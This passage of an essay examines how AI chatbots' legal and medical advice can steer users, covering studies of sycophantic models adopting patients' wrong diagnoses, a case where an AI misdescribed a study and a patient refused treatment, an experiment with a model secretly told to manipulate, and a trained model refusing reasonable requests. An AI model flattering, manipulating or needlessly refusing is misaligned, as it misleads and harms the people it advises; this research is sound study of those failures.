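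These figures support both sides equally. Some of the extra cases must come from people with good claims who could not have brought them before, and others from people like Dela Torre. To tell which is more common, researchers would need to know how many of the new cases succeed. If people without lawyers used to bring 110 of every 1,000 cases and win 11, and now bring 170 and win 17, models have helped more people enforce their rights without making the average case weaker. If they still win only 11, the extra cases have only cost people time and money. Federal courts are also a poor guide to the tenant's situation, since they rarely hear disputes over a deposit.

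People seem willing to act on a model's legal advice. Eike Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments in 2025 with 288 people who had no legal training. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a model's than on a lawyer's. In a later experiment, participants could tell the model's advice from the lawyer's more often than chance. These results show that the model's advice was attractive, but not that following it would have left anyone better off.

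The Oxford design would suit legal questions. Researchers could give participants the boiler dispute as a folder of letters, with the landlord's admission buried in the middle, and ask them whether it is too late to claim and what they would do next. Some participants would use a current model and others would search the internet. A third group should get half an hour with an adviser at a housing charity, because that is closer to what the tenant could get than a solicitor at £200 an hour.

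## How a model's advice can steer a choice

Half an hour with a housing adviser or a chatbot might change a tenant's mind about a landlord's offer. Good advice often changes people's minds, so this isn't a problem in itself. Whether the choice is still the tenant's own depends on how the advice influences him.

Suppose a model gets him to accept £600, half of his £1,200 deposit. It could do this in several ways:

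- Error: it misreads the rules and tells him that the landlord met the deadline.
- Persuasion: it points out that a court case could take months and that his rent is due. He can check these reasons and reject them.
- Framing: it calls the offer "£600 for certain" when it could have said "half of what you're owed". Both are true, but he may react to them differently.
- Manipulation: it plays on his fear of court, because the landlord's agent has set it up to make tenants settle.

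### When influence becomes manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting them. Persuasion offers reasons openly and coercion openly removes options, so neither is manipulation. On this account, hidden influence threatens autonomy because people can't take into account an influence they don't know about.

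Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is obvious. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. Janice can see what he is doing. Klenk therefore defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether the method reveals good reasons to the other person. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this indifference rather than carelessness, because many manipulators plan very carefully. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which defends a similar account, adds that people can manipulate others unintentionally.

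The disagreement about intent matters for models because it is unclear whether they have intentions. Suppose a model recommends a caesarean because the pregnant woman said she was dreading labour. Probably nobody intended her to choose surgery, so on Susser and colleagues' account nobody manipulated her. Klenk's account comes closer to covering the case. If a developer rewards a model for answers that people like, whether or not the answers give good reasons, that looks much like indifference.

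However, Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* notes that few philosophers have pursued an account of manipulation that doesn't require intent, because it could count too many things as manipulation. A badly designed leaflet could qualify. Another objection, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, is that a person can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates them, so researchers have to test whether manipulation reduces autonomy.

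We can assign responsibility without settling this. A developer is responsible if it designs a model to steer people covertly, or if it knows that a model tends to do so, could reduce the tendency, and releases the model anyway. If a clinic secretly instructs a model to favour its own treatments, the clinic bears most of the responsibility. Good intentions are only a partial excuse. Cardiff University's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* warns that well-meaning people may manipulate others unwittingly when AI writes or selects what they send.

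### Agreeing with the patient

In 2025 Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, refused the treatment his oncologist recommended. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) report in *The Patient Is Always Right?* that an AI system had wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication, which the treatment would make worse. His son consulted two doctors whose study the AI had cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the AI. Riley still refused. By the time he relented, it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

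Sycophancy probably comes largely from training on human feedback, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants and concluded that training was the likely cause. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* explains that a model can seem more helpful by assuming that the user is right.

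A model may accept a user's false premise even when it has the knowledge to correct it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked five models to explain why a drug was safer than the same drug under another name, which is like asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. Three GPT models still complied with all 50 requests.

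A patient's mistaken belief can also change a model's diagnosis. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested this on 1,273 cases from medical exam questions, with a model playing the patient. In one version, the patient described the case fully and fairly. In the other, the patient had settled on a wrong diagnosis and, without leaving anything out, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose one of four answers.

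GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% with the fair patient to 73.8% with the biased one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 72.8% to 65.8%, and ChatGPT-3.5's from 64.0% to 25.0%, which is no better than guessing. With the biased patient, 81% of ChatGPT-3.5's wrong answers were the patient's own diagnosis, so the model gave the patient's wrong diagnosis in about 61% of all cases (81% of the 75% it got wrong).

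The patient's diagnosis accounted for 46.7% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the third expected from random errors, since each question has three wrong options. But they had given the patient the wrong option that seemed most plausible, which would probably attract more than a third of the errors even without the patient's suggestion. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of the patient's influence.

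These are old models, and a slanted account of symptoms might mislead a human doctor too. An October 2026 experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues avoids both problems. They gave 1,391 cases to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which people can use for free. Each model received the full case and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Over the next three turns, the simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis but added no new symptoms.

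On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations. When that diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one, the average was 32.1%, while Claude's rate was 10.7% and Luna's was 15.7%. When patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had invented, Gemma-3-27B, a model with freely downloadable weights, accepted it in half of the conversations, Luna did so in 2.8%, and Claude never did.

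The patient's argument also mattered. Models adopted a simulated patient's diagnosis most often, in 43.0% of conversations, when the patient said that they had a rare disease and that doctors had dismissed them for years.

When a patient expressed only mild doubt, without suggesting a diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Some of these changes may have been improvements, because many of the cases were hard and a first answer could easily be wrong. But on the easier exam questions, when the patient insisted on a close but wrong diagnosis, every model's accuracy fell, by between 11 and 32 percentage points (about 12 each for Claude and Luna). The researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these results may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

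The pregnant woman is asking for a recommendation rather than a diagnosis, so some agreement with her would be reasonable. If she would rather have surgery than a difficult labour, that preference should affect what the model recommends but not the risks it reports. If its estimate of the risk of shoulder dystocia rises from 10% to 20% after she mentions her dread of labour, the estimate has shifted towards what she wants to hear.

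### Two true descriptions of one offer

Advice can steer a choice even if every figure in it is correct. Suppose again that the tenant has a 70% chance of winning back his whole £1,200 deposit, and that going to court costs him £120 whatever happens. A model could describe the landlord's offer as a gain for the tenant compared with getting nothing, or as a loss compared with getting the full deposit back.

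| What happens | Described as a gain | Described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| He accepts | He gains £600 | He loses £600 |
| He refuses and wins (70%) | He gains £1,080 | He loses £120 |
| He refuses and loses (30%) | He is £120 out of pocket | He loses £1,320 |

The two descriptions differ by £1,200 in every row, so they give the same information. But the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble, and a gamble to a sure loss. The tenant may therefore accept if he reads the middle column and refuse if he reads the last one.

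Doctors face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate". A model could likewise tell the pregnant woman that one in ten women like her will have shoulder dystocia or that nine in ten won't.

The choice of which facts to mention can steer people even more. If the model mentions the 70% chance of winning but leaves out the £120 cost, everything it says is true, but the tenant will overvalue going to court. He can correct for a slanted description by working out the chance of losing, but he can't account for a cost he has never heard of.

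Human advisers also choose what to mention and how to frame it, and some philosophers think this is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, has to mention either survival or death first. These philosophers argue that if every description pushes the patient one way or the other, deliberately choosing one can't be manipulative.

In the encyclopedia's counterexample, passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, a surgeon who can't avoid framing may still do wrong by picking the frame that will get the patient to agree.

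This reply seems right, and it suggests a realistic standard for models. A model can't be perfectly neutral, but it can give both columns of the table and include the costs. If the tenant wants to accept after reading one column and refuse after reading the other, he has learned that he needs to think about how much the money matters to him.

### Links to companies that sell the treatment

Businesses can influence a model's advice without paying its developer. When a model searches the web before it answers, a company that gets its pages into the search results may get its claims into the answer too.

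Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study of chatbot advice on stem cell treatments. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots questions such as whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease or are good for autism. Their 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

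The share of for-profit providers was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. This variation suggests that developers have considerable control over the problem, and it makes it harder for the developers with the worst results to blame the web.

About one in six of the for-profit links (17.3%) led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, an autism therapy that the researchers had not asked about. They believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells purely to appear in search results. On Susser and colleagues' account, the clinics could be manipulating parents through the chatbot. A parent who sees a reputable-looking link in an answer has no easy way to know that it is there because of a clinic's marketing.

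The figures count only links, so they don't show how often the chatbots repeated a clinic's claims or whether any parent paid for treatment. They also exclude advertisements that companies pay to place in an assistant. The encyclopedia notes that some philosophers think advertising subverts people's autonomy, while Michael Phillips, drawing on a large body of evidence, argues that critics vastly overestimate its power. A labelled advertisement beside an answer is at least open, but if a clinic secretly paid to change the recommendation itself, the influence would clearly be hidden.

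### A model with instructions to change people's minds

The best evidence on deliberate persuasion comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It reports nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro on health, finance and public policy, involving 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India.

In the health experiments, people chose between two invented food supplements, such as a sleep aid that works quickly but can cause grogginess and a slower one with fewer side effects. They rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after learning more. One group talked to a model with a secret goal of promoting one supplement and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model with the same secret goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with favourable reviews of one supplement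 and critical reviews of the other.

The model instructed to manipulate people switched more of them to the supplement it promoted than the other model or the cards did. But the model without those instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Neither model significantly changed how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, or asked to consult a health adviser. The model was much more persuasive about investments.

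This is only slightly reassuring about health. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment can't show how far they or the model moved people from what they would have chosen with balanced information. Akbulut and colleagues think safety training may have made the model duller on health topics, and people did find it more repetitive there. A company could train a model without such limits. A choice between invented supplements is also a poor guide to how someone with cancer would respond.

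The researchers also had another model look for eight manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. More tactics didn't reliably mean more success. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. A developer therefore can't measure a model's ability to steer people just by counting manipulative phrases.

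Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails. EU law is narrower because, as they note, the AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

### When both sides expect to win

None of DeepMind's experiments involved legal advice, where flattery could cost people money. A tenant who asks a model whether he has a strong case may hear that he does, and turn down a fair offer. Prince points out that models also rarely admit when they don't know the answer.

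If his chance of winning is *p*, refusing is worth £1,200 × *p* − £120 on average. This exceeds the £600 offer only if *p* is above 60%. Suppose his real chance is 50%, but a model biased towards pleasing him estimates it at 70%. He will expect £720 from going to court when he should expect £480, so refusing the £600 offer costs him £120 on average.

The landlord may be asking a model too. Suppose he would also pay £120 to go to court. If both sides know that the tenant has a 50% chance of winning, the tenant should accept anything above £480 and the landlord should pay anything up to £720, so they can agree on £600. Now suppose the tenant's model gives him a 70% chance of winning, and the landlord's model gives the landlord 60%. The tenant will hold out for at least £720, and the landlord will pay no more than £600 (0.4 × 1,200 + 120). Because each has been told he will probably win, they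 will go to court and spend £240 between them.

No published experiment seems to measure how often flattering advice makes people refuse good offers. The experiments by Schneiders and colleagues showed that people were willing to act on a model's legal advice, but not whether flattering advice had this effect. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI alleges something similar, but it is one disputed case.

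Researchers could easily measure part of the problem by giving a model the same dispute many times, writing as the tenant in half the conversations and as the landlord in the other half. The two estimated chances of winning should add up to about 100%. If the model gives the tenant 70% and the landlord 60%, the total is 130%, and the model is favouring whoever asks. The tenant could try this test himself before Friday.

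### Which remedies help

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to consider alternatives. Zuo and colleagues told their models to consider all relevant medical aspects before answering the biased patient. This raised every model's accuracy, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. GPT-4o regained more than half of the accuracy it had lost, while ChatGPT-3.5 regained only 4.6 of the 39 points it had lost. Telling the models to watch for the patient's bias had mixed results, and telling them to separate facts from opinions made four of the six worse. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested 20 models in 600 medical conversations and also found that instructions against sycophancy helped several models but didn't eliminate unsafe agreement.

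The radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses agreed with the model's mistakes more often than those who saw only one. A list may help the tenant notice an option he had missed, but it won't necessarily help him choose well.

Zuo and colleagues got larger gains by having a second model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis. They report that this recovered most or all of the lost accuracy for five of the six models. But o1-mini also diagnosed more accurately than the original models when the patient was unbiased, so a fairer test is how much lower its accuracy was with the biased patient than with the unbiased one.

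| Model that talked to the patient | Points lost when it made the diagnosis | Points lost when o1-mini made the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |

By this measure, the second model helped the weaker models a lot, helped Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly, and made GPT-4o more vulnerable to the patient's bias. The second model still received the patient's slanted account, so its opinion was not fully independent.

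Training seems more promising than instructions. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests, each paired with a clear refusal. Afterward, the model rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that it had not seen in training, up from 12 before the training. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a model that refuses too much may leave people without help.

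Asking about values first should make a recommendation fit the person better, but it also gives a sycophantic model more to agree with. The pregnant woman could reduce this problem by asking for the figures in one conversation, without saying what she hopes for, and discussing her preferences in another. The model would then estimate the risks without knowing which answer she wanted.

Statements of uncertainty help only if they are informative. Manoranjan and colleagues had their models rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and nearly every leading diagnosis got a 4 or a 5. Even the most confident diagnoses changed under pressure. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, abandoned 1.9% of them when the patient asked a neutral question and 26.7% when the patient expressed mild doubt. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5% after mild doubt. A patient who sees "very confident" therefore learns little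 about whether the model will give the same diagnosis later in the conversation.

Warning labels are easy to add, and lawmakers have considered them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with people even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but had no detectable effect on how convinced they were that they had been in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit.

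The participants saw a warning throughout the conversation, but it seems to have changed their opinion of the chatbot more than the chatbot's effect on them. This casts doubt on the idea that hidden influence stops being a problem once people know about it. Medical and legal questions may differ from personal quarrels, because people can check some of the facts.

A label on paid or commercial content could work better than a general warning, because parents would know which link to doubt. Researchers would still need to test whether parents then look elsewhere, not just whether they say they trust the link less.
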